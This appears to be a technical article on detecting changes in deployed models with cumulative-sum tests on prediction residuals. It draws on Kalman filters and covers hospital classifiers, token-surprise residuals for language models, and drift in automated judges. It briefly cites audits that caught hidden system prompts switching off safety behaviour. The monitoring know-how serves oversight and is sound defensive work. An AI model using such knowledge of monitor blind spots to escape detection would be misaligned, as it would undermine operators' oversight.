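# Monitoring deployed models with cumulative sums of prediction residuals: what carries over from tracking filters

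## How a tracking filter notices that its model is wrong

Change detection is the branch of statistics concerned with deciding, as data arrive, whether the process behind them has changed. Engineers developed much of it for navigation systems, factory lines and vibrating machinery, where a small fault can do harm long before anyone sees it in the raw readings. Deployed machine-learning models pose a similar problem. No error message appears when a supplier replaces the weights behind a hosted language model without telling its users, or when a hospital keeps using a risk forecast after a new treatment has changed the risks.

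A tracking filter is an algorithm that estimates a moving quantity from noisy measurements. It predicts each measurement before it arrives, and the residual is the measured value minus the predicted one. While the filter's model fits, the residuals scatter randomly around zero. When the model stops fitting, they often become mostly positive or mostly negative. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test adds up the residuals and raises an alarm when the total grows too large.

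### The filter and its innovations

Take a filter that follows the temperature of a large water tank through an imprecise thermometer. Between one reading and the next, the true temperature xₜ moves by a random step wₜ with mean zero and variance Q. The thermometer reads yₜ = xₜ + vₜ, where the error vₜ has mean zero and variance R. The Kalman filter, the standard algorithm for models of this kind, keeps an estimate m of the temperature and repeats four calculations:

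1. Prediction. The random step averages zero, so the prediction for time t is simply the last estimate, mₜ₋₁. Call the variance of its error P.
2. Innovation. When the reading arrives, the filter computes eₜ = yₜ − mₜ₋₁. This residual has a name of its own, the innovation, because the prediction used all the earlier readings and only the new information is left.
3. Innovation variance. The innovation contains the error of the prediction and the error of the thermometer, so its variance is S = P + R.
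4. Update. The new estimate is mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + K·eₜ, with the gain K = P/S. The error variance drops to (1 − K)P, and the next random step adds Q to it, which gives the P of the next round.

With Q = 1 and R = 2, P settles at 2, S at 4 and K at one half. If the last estimate was 20.0 degrees and the thermometer reads 23.0, the innovation is 3 and the estimate moves halfway, to 21.5. Dividing the innovation by its predicted standard deviation, √4 = 2, gives a standardised residual of 1.5. Chen, Biggie and colleagues (2023), in *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization*, write the same equations in matrix form for many quantities at once.

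When the model and both variances are right, the innovations are white: they have mean zero, constant variance (once P has settled) and no correlation between different times. A few lines of algebra show why. Write dₜ = xₜ − mₜ₋₁ for the error of the prediction, so that eₜ = dₜ + vₜ. The update and the next random step turn this error into

dₜ₊₁ = (1 − K)dₜ − K·vₜ + wₜ₊₁.

The next innovation is dₜ₊₁ + vₜ₊₁. Its covariance with eₜ is (1 − K)P − K·R, which equals P − K·S, and this is zero exactly when K = P/S. This is the filter's gain, and it leaves nothing in an innovation that could help to predict the next. With a gain of 0.2 in the tank example, the filter reacts too slowly, P rises to 3 and S to 5, and consecutive innovations have a correlation of 0.4. With a gain of 0.8, it overreacts, and the correlation is about −0.26. Basseville and Nikiforov state more generally in *Detection of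 Abrupt Changes* that, among state observers of this form, only the Kalman filter leaves independent residuals when there is noise.

*Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) lists the strict conditions: correct models of motion and measurement, noises that are white, Gaussian and independent of each other and of the initial error, and variances in the filter that match the true ones. If the noise is not Gaussian, the innovations remain uncorrelated, but a nonlinear predictor might still find some pattern in them. The innovations can also be white when the filter's variances are wrong. The gain in the tank example depends only on the ratio of Q to R, so doubling both from their true values leaves the gain and the white innovations unchanged but makes the predicted variance S twice as large as it should be. *Introduction to the Kalman Filter and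 Tuning its Statistics* (2015) warns that the gain can be correct even when Q and R are far from their true values.

The same text states a stronger form of a 1970 theorem by Thomas Kailath, in which a wrong gain also moves the mean of the innovations away from zero. In the tank example, a poor gain makes the innovations correlated but does not shift their mean, because the recursion for dₜ has no constant term. A lasting non-zero mean requires a disturbance from outside the model.

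How a lasting shift shows up in the innovations depends on the filter. *Mean Shift Detection for State Space Models* (Kuhn, Mandjes and Taimre, 2015) uses the formula for this effect, whose size varies at first and then, under weak conditions, settles to a constant. If the tank begins to warm by one degree per reading, the mean innovation goes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and on towards 2, which is one standard deviation, and stays there for as long as the warming lasts. If the thermometer instead suddenly reads 4 degrees too high, the mean innovation is 4, then 2, 1, 0.5 and on towards zero as the filter's estimate moves to the false level. The fault soon becomes undetectable, which can happen with any predictor that keeps adjusting to what it measures.

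### Page's cumulative sum

Looking at each standardised residual zₜ by itself, and raising an alarm when one falls outside ±3, is the simplest test. It works for large jumps. A slow warming that moves the mean by half a standard deviation will rarely produce a value that large, though it will produce many that are slightly too high. E. S. Page, writing in 1954 about the continuous inspection of factory output, proposed to add the values up:

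Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k), starting from C₀ = 0, with an alarm when Cₜ exceeds h.

Many texts write Sₜ for this sum, but here it is C because S is the innovation variance. The allowance k is subtracted at every step, and h is the threshold. A second sum, with −zₜ in place of zₜ, detects downward shifts, and the two together make the two-sided CUSUM. Here are eight invented residuals with k = 0.5 and h = 5. The first three come from normal operation, and the mean is higher from the fourth on.

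| t | zₜ | zₜ − k | Upper sum | Lower sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.1 | −1.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 3.9 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 5.2 (alarm) | 0 |

At t = 1 the residual is positive but smaller than the allowance, so the upper sum would fall to −0.1 and the rule resets it to zero. The second residual would also take it below zero, so it stays at zero while the lower sum rises briefly. From the third residual on, every value exceeds the allowance and the upper sum rises at every step. It passes 5 at the eighth residual, the fifth after the change, although no single residual came near 3. The upper sum was last zero after t = 2, which gives a rough estimate of t = 3 for the start of the change, one step early. The average residual from t = 3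 to t = 8, about 1.4, is a rough estimate of the size of the shift.

The allowance comes from a likelihood ratio. Suppose that the standardised residuals are independent and normal with variance 1, and that a change moves their mean from 0 to δ. The log of the ratio of the probability density of z after the change to its density before is δz − δ²/2, or δ(z − δ/2). Dropping the constant factor δ, which only rescales the threshold, leaves z − k with k = δ/2, so the allowance is half the shift that the operator most wants to catch. Each term averages −k before the change, so the sum keeps falling back to zero, and δ − k = +k after it, so the sum climbs. The test is optimal only for the chosen δ, and the true size of a future shift is seldom known. Basseville and Nikiforov list some ways to choose δ: the smallest shift that matters, the most likely one, or the one that would do the most harm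 if it went undetected.

Without the reset to zero, the test would be too slow to be useful after a long quiet period. After a thousand quiet observations, a plain sum of z − 0.5 would stand near −500. A shift of one standard deviation would then add 0.5 per step on average, so the sum would need about another thousand observations to climb back to zero. Page based the reset on the sequential probability ratio test, which adds up log-likelihood ratios until the total is high enough to accept a change or low enough to reject it. He restarted the test after every rejection and suggested on intuitive grounds that zero was the best level at which to reject, which later authors proved.

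Two numbers describe how such a test performs. The in-control average run length is the average number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of observations between a change and the alarm. A higher threshold lengthens both, and formulas connect them to k and h. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter on industrial quality control, gives computed averages for a two-sided CUSUM and for the single-value test at ±3, both on independent normal values whose mean and variance before the change are known:

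| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Single-value test at ±3 | CUSUM with k = 0.5, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM gives fewer false alarms and still finds a shift of one standard deviation four times as fast. This is because a shift of δ adds nδ to the sum over n observations, while the sum's random scatter grows only as √n. After 16 observations, a shift of half a standard deviation has added 8 to a sum whose scatter is 4, whereas in any single observation the shift is half the size of the noise. The CUSUM is slower to detect large jumps (last row), which are obvious without accumulation, so quality engineers often run both tests side by side.

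Very small shifts still take a long time to detect. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) plots a simulated series whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. The change is too small to see by eye, but a CUSUM of log-likelihood ratios with a threshold of 2 raises an alarm 60 observations later. With a threshold of 1, it would have raised a false alarm at observation 112. The delay of 60 was short by luck. After a shift this small, the sum rises by only 0.005 per observation on average, or 0.3 over 60 observations, so the rest of the sum came from chance variation.

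According to Xie and colleagues, Gary Lorden showed that when false alarms must be very rare, no procedure with the same false-alarm rate as the CUSUM has a noticeably shorter average detection delay in the worst case, and later work proved a slightly modified CUSUM exactly optimal. These theorems assume independent observations and known distributions before and after the change. Raw measurements of a changing quantity are far from independent, since a tank that is warm at one reading is likely to be warm at the next. Kuhn and colleagues give this as the reason for running the test on the innovations, which are independent when the filter's model is right and the noise is Gaussian.

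Engineers combine the two tools in several ways. *From Static to Dynamic Tag Population Estimation* (2015) uses a Kalman-type filter to count the electronic tags around a reader, and runs a two-sided CUSUM on the standardised innovations to detect when the number of tags changes. *Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables Using Distributed Deformation Sensing* (2026) tests whether the mean innovation over a sliding window is zero, to detect outside disturbances to undersea cables. In *Statistical Signal Processing Approaches to Fault Detection*, Gustafsson feeds the squared size of the residuals into a CUSUM, restarts it at zero after each alarm, and connects it back to an adaptive filter. This feedback eases the trade-off in the tank example between a low gain, which gives smooth estimates, and a high gain, which follows real changes quickly.

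### From the filter to a deployed model

For some of a deployed model's outputs, the actual outcome later becomes known. For example, a hospital might use a classifier to predict, from the record of each patient going home, the probability of readmission within 30 days. The outcome is whether the patient came back, which may not be known for 30 days and is never known for a patient who moves abroad. If 20 patients go home each day, a detection delay of ten observations is half a day, and waiting for outcomes adds as much as a month. Monitoring is even harder for most exchanges with a language model, because nobody ever records whether the answer was right.

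Three kinds of change can affect such a system. Suppose 80 per cent of the patients belong to a group with a 5 per cent risk of readmission and the rest to a group with a 20 per cent risk, so that 8 per cent are readmitted overall.

- An input shift changes the distribution of inputs while the relation of outcome to input stays the same. In winter the two groups might become equally large. Readmissions rise to 12.5 per cent, and every single forecast is as good as it was.
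- A concept shift changes the relation between inputs and correct outcomes. If a home-care service closes and the risk in the smaller group climbs from 20 to 42.5 per cent, the overall rate is again 12.5 per cent, but the forecasts for that group are now far too low.
- A model change alters the deployed system itself: its weights, its serving software, or the system prompt, which is the standing text of instructions that a language model receives ahead of the user's words. Patients and risks stay as they were, and the outputs move.

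The readmission rate rises by the same amount in the first two cases, so a monitor that tracked only that rate could not distinguish the harmless case from the harmful one. The tank presents the same difficulty, because its temperature can change without a fault. The filter therefore subtracts the predicted temperature from the measured one, and the difference, called the innovation, contains only the change that its model did not predict. To use this method on a deployed model, an operator needs a prediction to subtract, and the source of that prediction depends on the kind of model.

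The hospital's classifier corresponds to the filter. It issues a forecast before the outcome is known, and the residual is the outcome (1 for a readmission, 0 for none) minus the forecast. If the residuals stay above or below zero on average, the forecasts no longer fit the patients, either because the risks have changed or because someone has changed the classifier. Unlike a Kalman filter, which corrects itself after each measurement, a classifier with fixed weights behaves like a filter with a gain of zero, so a lasting error stays in the residuals at full size instead of fading as the thermometer's did. But the algebra that made the innovations white relied on the right gain, so it does not apply to a fixed classifier.

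When an operator monitors a language model, the model corresponds to the target, and records of how often it refuses requests, how long its answers are or which tools it calls correspond to the thermometer readings. The model does not forecast these records. It does compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), but comparing the tokens with those probabilities cannot reveal a change in the model, because the software draws the tokens from the same probabilities. New weights would change both together, and the residuals would still average zero.

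A separate predictor therefore has to forecast the language model's behaviour, and it must not change when the model does. This makes an alarm harder to interpret than in the hospital, because the language model may have changed, or users may have begun to send prompts that the predictor never handled well. The operator cannot avoid the second problem simply by letting the predictor learn continuously from the model's latest answers, because it would then adapt to a changed model, just as the tank filter adapted to a faulty thermometer.

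## Choosing a residual for a deployed model

The simplest way to monitor a language model is to track a raw output, such as its refusal rate or average answer length, but these can change with the traffic even when the model does not. Suppose a model refuses 2 per cent of ordinary requests and 60 per cent of borderline ones, and 5 per cent of the traffic is borderline. The overall refusal rate is 4.9 per cent. If a news story raises the borderline share to 15 per cent, the refusal rate climbs to 10.7 per cent, although the model treats every request as before. A CUSUM on this rate would raise a false alarm, as it would on the hospital's raw readmission rate.

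*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists other causes that can move such a score, including new users, a model update, changed tools and a new refusal policy. The four residuals below subtract predictions from different sources, so they need different data and miss different changes.

### Outcome minus forecast

For a yes-or-no outcome y (1 or 0) with forecast probability p, the standardised residual is

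z = (y − p) / √(p(1 − p)).

If the event really has probability p, then y − p equals 1 − p with probability p, and −p with probability 1 − p. Its mean is p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0 and its variance is p(1 − p), so z has mean 0 and variance 1. In the hospital example, a patient with a forecast of 20 per cent has a z of 2 if readmitted and −0.5 if not. For a forecast of 5 per cent, the values are 4.36 and −0.23.

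The residuals average zero in both groups, so the overall mean stays at zero in a winter when the groups become equally large. When the home-care service closes and the risk in the smaller group climbs to 42.5 per cent, that group's mean residual rises to 0.225/0.4, or 0.56, but the mean over all patients rises to only 0.11. A separate CUSUM for the smaller group accumulates the same total shift without the noise from the other 80 per cent of patients, so the shift is about 2.2 times as large relative to the noise. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) reports a similar effect in simulated monitoring of a language-model product. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild drop in quality confined to one topic, but one with a separate test for each topic did.

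The standardised residual can be very large when an unlikely outcome occurs. A single readmission gives a value above 3 at a forecast of 5 per cent and nearly 32 at a forecast of 0.1 per cent. Operators can keep forecasts away from 0 and 1, or use y − p without dividing by its standard deviation. That residual still averages zero, but its variance changes with the mix of patients.

It also misses any change that leaves the forecasts right on average. If a new version of the classifier gave every patient the overall rate of 8 per cent, the mean residual would stay at zero, but the forecasts would no longer distinguish between patients. Separate sums for the two groups would reveal the fault, because their mean residuals would be 0.44 and −0.11.

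Timing also matters, because the hospital learns of a readmission on the day it happens but can record a non-readmission only after 30 days. If it fed outcomes to the monitor as they arrived, the newest patients would contribute only readmissions and the sum would jump. The hospital therefore has to wait the full 30 days before adding any patient's residual, even if that patient is readmitted sooner.

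### The probability integral transform

Some models forecast a whole distribution, for example of how many days a patient will stay. The probability integral transform places each outcome y in its forecast distribution:

u = F(y),

where F(y) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than y. If the forecasts are right, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In the tank example, the filter forecast a normal distribution with mean 20 and standard deviation 2, so a reading of 23 gives u = 0.933. Converting 0.933 back to a normal score returns 1.5, the standardised innovation. The transform therefore extends the standardised residual to forecasts of any shape.

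The statistician Philip Dawid made the transform central to his prequential ("predictive sequential") approach of 1984, which judges a forecasting system only by the forecasts it issued and the outcomes that followed. Each forecast may use all earlier outcomes, and if the forecasts of a continuous quantity are correct, the values of u are independent as well as uniform. The transform is older than Dawid's approach, and Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, credit it to a 1948 paper by David and Johnson.

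When outcomes are discrete, F rises in steps, so u needs a random element. The usual method is to draw u at random from within the step for the observed outcome. If the forecast probability of readmission is 20 per cent, a patient who is not readmitted gets a random value between 0 and 0.8, and one who is readmitted gets a random value between 0.8 and 1. For yes-or-no outcomes, this method adds noise and has no advantage over z.

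The advantage is in detecting changes of spread or shape. If stays become more variable than forecast, u clusters near 0 and 1 while its mean remains one half. An ordinary CUSUM on u would miss this, so the operator needs a statistic that responds to spread. No test on u alone can detect forecasts that ignore useful information, because a model that forecasts the hospital's overall distribution for every patient also produces uniform values.

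Zhu and colleagues adapted the transform to language models, where no true outcome exists. They sent each prompt once to a hosted service and 100 times to their own copy of the model that the service claimed to run. They scored every response and recorded where the service's score fell among the other 100. If the two models are the same, these positions are uniformly distributed whatever the prompts are. Of five scores, the average logarithm of each token's rank among the candidates separated models best, ahead of the more obvious log-likelihood. The test reliably detected hidden system prompts that switched off safety behaviour. It was less sensitive to models compressed to 4 bits per weight and could barely detect most 8-bit versions.

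### A score minus its expected value

An operator without true outcomes can still score each response automatically, for refusal, length or quality. The residual is

r = s − g(x),

where s is the score and g(x) is the score that a separate predictor expects for input x. The operator fits the predictor on a reference period and then freezes it. For refusals, g(x) is a probability, and dividing by √(g(1 − g)) standardises the residual as before.

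In the opening example, a predictor that has learned the refusal rates of 2 and 60 per cent keeps the mean residual at zero throughout the news story. If an update makes the model refuse 80 per cent of borderline requests, the residual averages 0.2 on those requests. The predictor must be right on average for each kind of request, but it doesn't have to predict individual responses well. A predictor that always predicted 4.9 per cent would have all the faults of the raw rate.

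The main weakness is traffic unlike anything in the reference period. Suppose the news story brings a new kind of request, which the unchanged model refuses 90 per cent of the time but the predictor treats as an ordinary borderline case. The residual then averages 0.3 on those requests, as it might if the model had become stricter. Sending the same test prompts every day avoids this problem by holding the inputs constant, but it doesn't show how the model handles other requests. The residual can also reveal only changes that affect the score, so one based on refusals will not show that the answers have become less accurate.

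### Token surprise minus expected surprise

At each step, a language model gives every candidate token v a probability p(v). The surprise of the token that appears is −log p(token), and its expected value is the entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(v) log p(v). The residual is the difference:

e = −log p(token) − H(p).

If the software draws the token from p, the mean of e is

Σ p(v)·(−log p(v)) − H(p) = H(p) − H(p) = 0.

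This holds for every prompt and any preceding text, so a shift in the inputs cannot change the mean. It also makes the residuals a martingale difference sequence, meaning that each residual has mean zero given everything known before it. The hospital's residuals have mean zero for each kind of patient only if the forecasts are calibrated for that kind, but no calibration is needed here because p is the distribution that produced the token.

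In this example, the reference model gives three candidate tokens, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The expected surprise is 1.040 nats, so the residual is −0.347 for token A and +0.347 for B or C.

| Source of the tokens | A | B | C | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| More confident model | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.139 |
| Fault that blocks the likeliest token | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.347 |
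| Model that now prefers B to C | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |

Real systems have had faults like the one in the third row. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's serving software that kept the most likely tokens from appearing. It put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts, and nobody detected it for weeks.

The last row shows a change that the mean residual misses. If the tokens come from another distribution q, the mean is Σ (q(v) − p(v))·(−log p(v)), and *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) derives a formula of the same form for a related residual. The sum is zero when probability moves only between tokens that are equally likely under p, or when opposing shifts cancel. Karvonen and colleagues confirmed that a misconfigured model can have the same mean surprise as the reference, and that detectors based on this mean then do little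 better than chance.

The probabilities must come from a frozen reference copy of the model, which the operator runs separately over the same prompt and response. If the more confident model in the table were scored by its own probabilities, its residual would average zero (0.819 − 0.819) and look normal.

The copy also needs the same sampling settings as the deployed model. A temperature of 0.5, which favours likely tokens, changes the reference probabilities to 0.667, 0.167 and 0.167. If the operator scores those tokens with the probabilities for temperature 1, the mean residual is −0.116 even though nothing has changed. This offset differs from prompt to prompt, so the monitor would again respond to changes in the traffic. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so the operator can compare tokens directly.

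The same model gives slightly different results on different hardware, because processors add numbers in different orders. Karvonen and colleagues allow for this by setting their thresholds on data from several acceptable hardware set-ups. They also describe a more sensitive test for operators who know the random seed behind each response, which compares the served token with the one the reference would have drawn. Detecting some faults, such as compressed weights, takes roughly five to ten times as many samples with plain surprise as with this test.

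Subtracting the entropy matters because expected surprise varies widely between texts. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports a median entropy of 0.02 nats per token for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web pages. But the subtraction can also remove some of the signal. Large models' entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats higher on another model's answers than on their own, so if someone replaces the deployed model, the reference copy's expected surprise will probably rise along with its actual surprise. An operator with stable traffic could usefully plot the entropy as well.

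The operator needs the residual's variance to standardise it. For each token, this variance is Σ p(v) log² p(v) − H(p)². *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), a method for recognising machine-written text, adds these variances over a whole passage and divides the summed residual, with its sign reversed, by the square root of the total. In the example above, 100 tokens from the more confident model would give an expected sum of −13.9 against a standard deviation of 3.5, which is about four standard deviations below zero.

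Many hosted models return only a few of their token probabilities. *Glimpse* (2024) estimates the rest. After the word "President", a model might give 0.37 to "Joe", 0.24 to "Biden" and 0.11 to "Donald", leaving 0.28 to spread over all other tokens. These estimates do not solve the monitoring problem, because they still depend on probabilities from the service that may have changed. An operator who cannot obtain a frozen copy could score the responses with another open model, but the mean residual would no longer be zero for every prompt. A separate predictor would have to supply the expected surprise, as in the previous residual but with surprise as the score.

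The token residual does not measure whether answers are correct. If tax rates change and an unchanged model keeps quoting last year's rates, the residual's mean stays at zero.

### When outcomes are missing

A hospital or bank that cannot wait for outcomes might estimate the model's errors instead. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the first model's error from the input. Because these predictions are poor, they use them only to sort cases, flagging those above a cut-off. They choose the cut-off on labelled data so that most flagged cases have large errors. In deployment they track the share of cases flagged, and raise an alarm when a lower bound on the share of large errors exceeds an upper bound from the labelled data. The false-alarm guarantee assumes that wrongly flagged cases do not become more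 common after deployment. In their experiments this assumption held about half the time, and when it failed, the increase was often below one percentage point.

The method was tested on more than 7,000 artificial shifts in four tabular datasets, made by leaving some kinds of case out of the training data and bringing them back later. It detected 83 per cent of the harmful shifts, and 11 per cent of its alarms were false. A version that tracked the average predicted error detected 67 per cent, with 41 per cent false alarms. On census records from other states and years, the method detected 48 per cent of harmful shifts with 2 per cent false alarms, while the average-error version detected 1 per cent.

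These results concern one kind of harm, a shift towards inputs that the model handles badly. The error estimate depends only on the inputs. When the home-care service closes, the same kinds of patient keep arriving, so the estimate would not change even though the forecasts would be far too low. Replacing the classifier would also go undetected, for the same reason. The census data may include some changes like these, which could partly explain the lower detection rate.

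Collecting a few true outcomes removes this blind spot. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, select cases at random for labelling and use them to correct predictions for the rest. Applied to a residual r with predicted value r̂, their correction is

r* = r̂ + (r − r̂)·ξ/π,

where π is the probability of obtaining the true outcome and ξ is 1 if the operator obtains it and 0 if not. Since ξ averages π, r* averages r however bad the prediction is. Suppose the true error is 1, the predicted error is 0.1 and the operator labels one case in ten. A labelled case then counts as 0.1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.1 and an unlabelled one as 0.1, and the average is 1. The price of a bad prediction is large jumps, and hence slower detection. The predictor may even keep learning during deployment, which would be dangerous without true outcomes, because the random labels keep correcting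 it.

Csillag and colleagues apply the correction to e-values, measures of evidence that average at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true. In their monitoring trial, a model predicted types of forest cover, and they obtained true labels for about 0.5 per cent of cases. When they progressively corrupted the labels, the corrected test raised an alarm much sooner than a test on the labelled cases alone. A test that filled in the missing errors with predictions, but did not apply the correction, raised an alarm before the error rate passed the permitted limit. In a second trial with an abrupt change, the corrected method located the change, while the method using only the labelled cases detected nothing.

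Both trials used artificial changes in a single dataset. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea with running bounds on the error rate and includes tests on telecommunications monitoring.

### When the judge drifts

For language models, an automated judge usually stands in for a human rater. The judge is a second language model that scores each response. Its scores can serve as s in s − g(x), but they can change while the monitored product stays the same. This judge drift has two causes. *PromptOps* (2026) describes a fixed judge that comes to agree less with people because the traffic or the application's policies have changed. A supplier may also update the judge.

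Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, used the old and new versions of three open-weight models to judge the same research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma may have been slightly stricter, though the difference on ordinary proposals could have been due to chance. The new Mistral gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score but still wrote a specific justification for each one.

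On a CUSUM chart, the Qwen update would look like an improvement in the product. The Mistral update is worse for monitoring, because a score that hardly varies cannot show a later decline. Recalibration can correct a uniform shift in scores, but it cannot restore differences that are missing from the new scores. Zhang and Yang recommend checking a new judge with about 200 calls before switching to it.

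Li's method detects unannounced updates to the judge. The operator keeps a fixed set of human-rated responses, called anchors, and has the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. The product cannot affect these old responses, so a change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings must come from the judge. A stricter judge may also set off the alarm for falling product quality. Li's rule therefore attributes the change to the judge if the anchor alarm comes first or follows the quality alarm within a set number of items.

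In the main trials, the judge re-scored one of 200 anchors after every fifth item. Li replaced one Gemini judge with another that scored up to 0.07 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The monitor detected the switch in all 60 runs on chatbot answers, after a median of 498 items, and in 50 of 60 runs on summaries. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring per 20 items, it detected only 7 per cent of switches. When Li instead told the judge to score more strictly, the monitor correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries. Page–Hinkley, which is closely related to the CUSUM, raised few false alarms on the same anchor scores but detected the switch to the more lenient judge in only 8 per cent of runs on chatbot answers.

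An unchanged judge may misjudge new kinds of traffic. Detecting this requires fresh human ratings, because the anchors are old. The recommendation service in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) has people rate about 300 recent items every week, with extra weight on new products. It compares both the judge and each rater with the majority rating, and uses the raters' usual disagreement with the majority as the standard for the judge.

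### Matching the residual to the data

| Data available | Residual or substitute | Changes it can detect | Changes it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| True yes-or-no outcomes | (y − p)/√(p(1 − p)) | Concept shifts and model changes that make forecasts too high or too low | Errors that cancel; forecasts that no longer separate cases |
| True outcomes on a scale, with full forecast distributions | u = F(y) | The same, plus changes in spread or shape | Forecasts that ignore useful information |
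| True outcomes for a random subsample, with predictions for the rest | r̂ + (r − r̂)·ξ/π | The same as with all outcomes, but more slowly | The same as with all outcomes |
| Inputs only, after a labelled reference period | Estimated error (Amoukou and colleagues) | Shifts towards inputs that the model handles badly | Concept shifts and model changes on familiar inputs |
| Inputs and automatic scores | s − g(x) | Changes in the scored behaviour; new kinds of input or a changed judge can look the same | Anything the score does not measure |
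| A frozen copy of the language model and its sampling settings | −log p(token) − H(p) | Changes to weights, system prompt or serving software | Changes that leave the mean at zero; answers that have become outdated |

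## Are the residuals white when the inputs change?

A tracking filter with the right gain produces white innovations, but a fixed classifier has no gain to adjust. Its residuals stay white when the inputs change only if its forecasts are right on average for every kind of input that arrives and the operator standardises the residuals. If the forecasts are right on average only for the usual mix of inputs, the mean of the residuals shifts when that mix changes.

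### Noise and bias

Let f(x) be the forecast for a case with input x, and m(x) the true conditional mean, which is the average outcome over all cases with that input. For a yes-or-no outcome, m(x) is the true probability. The residual has two parts:

rₜ = yₜ − f(xₜ) = eₜ + b(xₜ), where eₜ = yₜ − m(xₜ) and b(x) = m(x) − f(x).

The noise eₜ is the error that even the best possible forecast would make. The bias b(x) is the average error of the actual forecast at input x. If earlier cases help predict the outcome, as they do while an infection spreads through a ward, x must include them. A forecast that ignores them has a bias that changes with the state of the outbreak.

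If b is zero for every input that arrives, each residual is pure noise, with mean zero given its input and everything that happened before. The residuals are then a martingale difference sequence. They are uncorrelated because, given the past, an earlier residual rₜ₋ₖ is a fixed number, so the average of rₜ·rₜ₋ₖ is that number times the average of rₜ, which is zero. This argument doesn't depend on how the inputs are distributed, so they can shift, follow the seasons or come in long runs of the same kind.

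The variance can still change. In the hospital, y − p has a variance of 0.0475 for a forecast of 5 per cent and 0.16 for a forecast of 20 per cent. When winter raises the share of high-risk patients from 20 to 50 per cent, the average variance rises from 0.070 to 0.104. Standardising gives every patient's residual a variance of 1, and the residuals are then white. They are still not identically distributed, because low-risk patients produce rarer and larger jumps, which affects the false-alarm rate.

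If b is not zero, an input shift moves the mean residual to the average of b over the new inputs. The residuals can also become correlated:

Cov(rₜ, rₜ₊ₖ) = Cov(b(xₜ), b(xₜ₊ₖ)) + Cov(eₜ, b(xₜ₊ₖ)).

The first term is positive when similar inputs arrive close together. The second is zero unless outcomes influence later inputs. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) shows on synthetic data that correlation over time in the inputs produces correlation in the outcomes, which a standard test detected. Subtracting a correct forecast, m(x), removes this correlation from the residuals, but subtracting a biased forecast leaves some of it.

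For the token-surprise residual, b is zero for every prompt by construction if the reference copy matches the deployed model. For the other residuals, whether b is zero depends on how good the forecasts are.

### Two groups with opposite errors

Even a small bias can matter. Suppose a classifier always forecasts 0.5, while the true rate is 0.55 in group A and 0.45 in group B, so the bias is +0.05 in group A and −0.05 in group B. The groups are equally common overall, but cases from the same group arrive in runs. Each case has a 0.005 probability of being from a different group than the previous one, so the average run lasts 200 cases.

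Every residual is +0.5 or −0.5, so the variance is 0.25. The correlation between the groups of two cases is multiplied by 1 − 2 × 0.005 = 0.99 for each step between them, so the covariance of residuals k cases apart is 0.0025 × 0.99ᵏ. The correlation between neighbouring residuals is therefore 0.0025 × 0.99/0.25 = 0.0099. An estimate of this correlation from n residuals has a standard error of about 1/√n, so the true correlation reaches two standard errors only when n is (2/0.0099)², or about 40,800.

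Such a weak correlation looks harmless, but it fades so slowly that it adds up. The scatter of a long sum depends on the long-run variance, which includes the covariances at all distances:

0.25 + 2 × 0.0025 × (0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.25 + 0.005 × 99 = 0.745.

A long sum of these residuals, such as a CUSUM, has about three times the variance of a sum of white residuals, so its standard deviation is about 1.7 times as large. A monitor set to detect smaller changes can be spoiled by a smaller bias. During a run from group A, for example, the standardised residual averages 0.1. To detect shifts of 0.1 standard deviations, the operator would set the allowance to 0.05, and a run of 200 cases would then add about 10 to the CUSUM although nothing had changed. With an allowance of 0.5, the same run would have little effect on the CUSUM, because each term would average −0.4.

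Now suppose the traffic moves permanently to 80 per cent group A. The mean residual becomes 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.03, or 0.06 standard deviations. With an allowance of 0.05, the CUSUM climbs by 0.01 per case on average until it raises an alarm. The alarm has a real cause, because the forecasts are now 3 percentage points too low overall. But neither the classifier nor the rate in either group has changed, and the new mix has only exposed an error that was already there.

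### Why calibration on average is not enough

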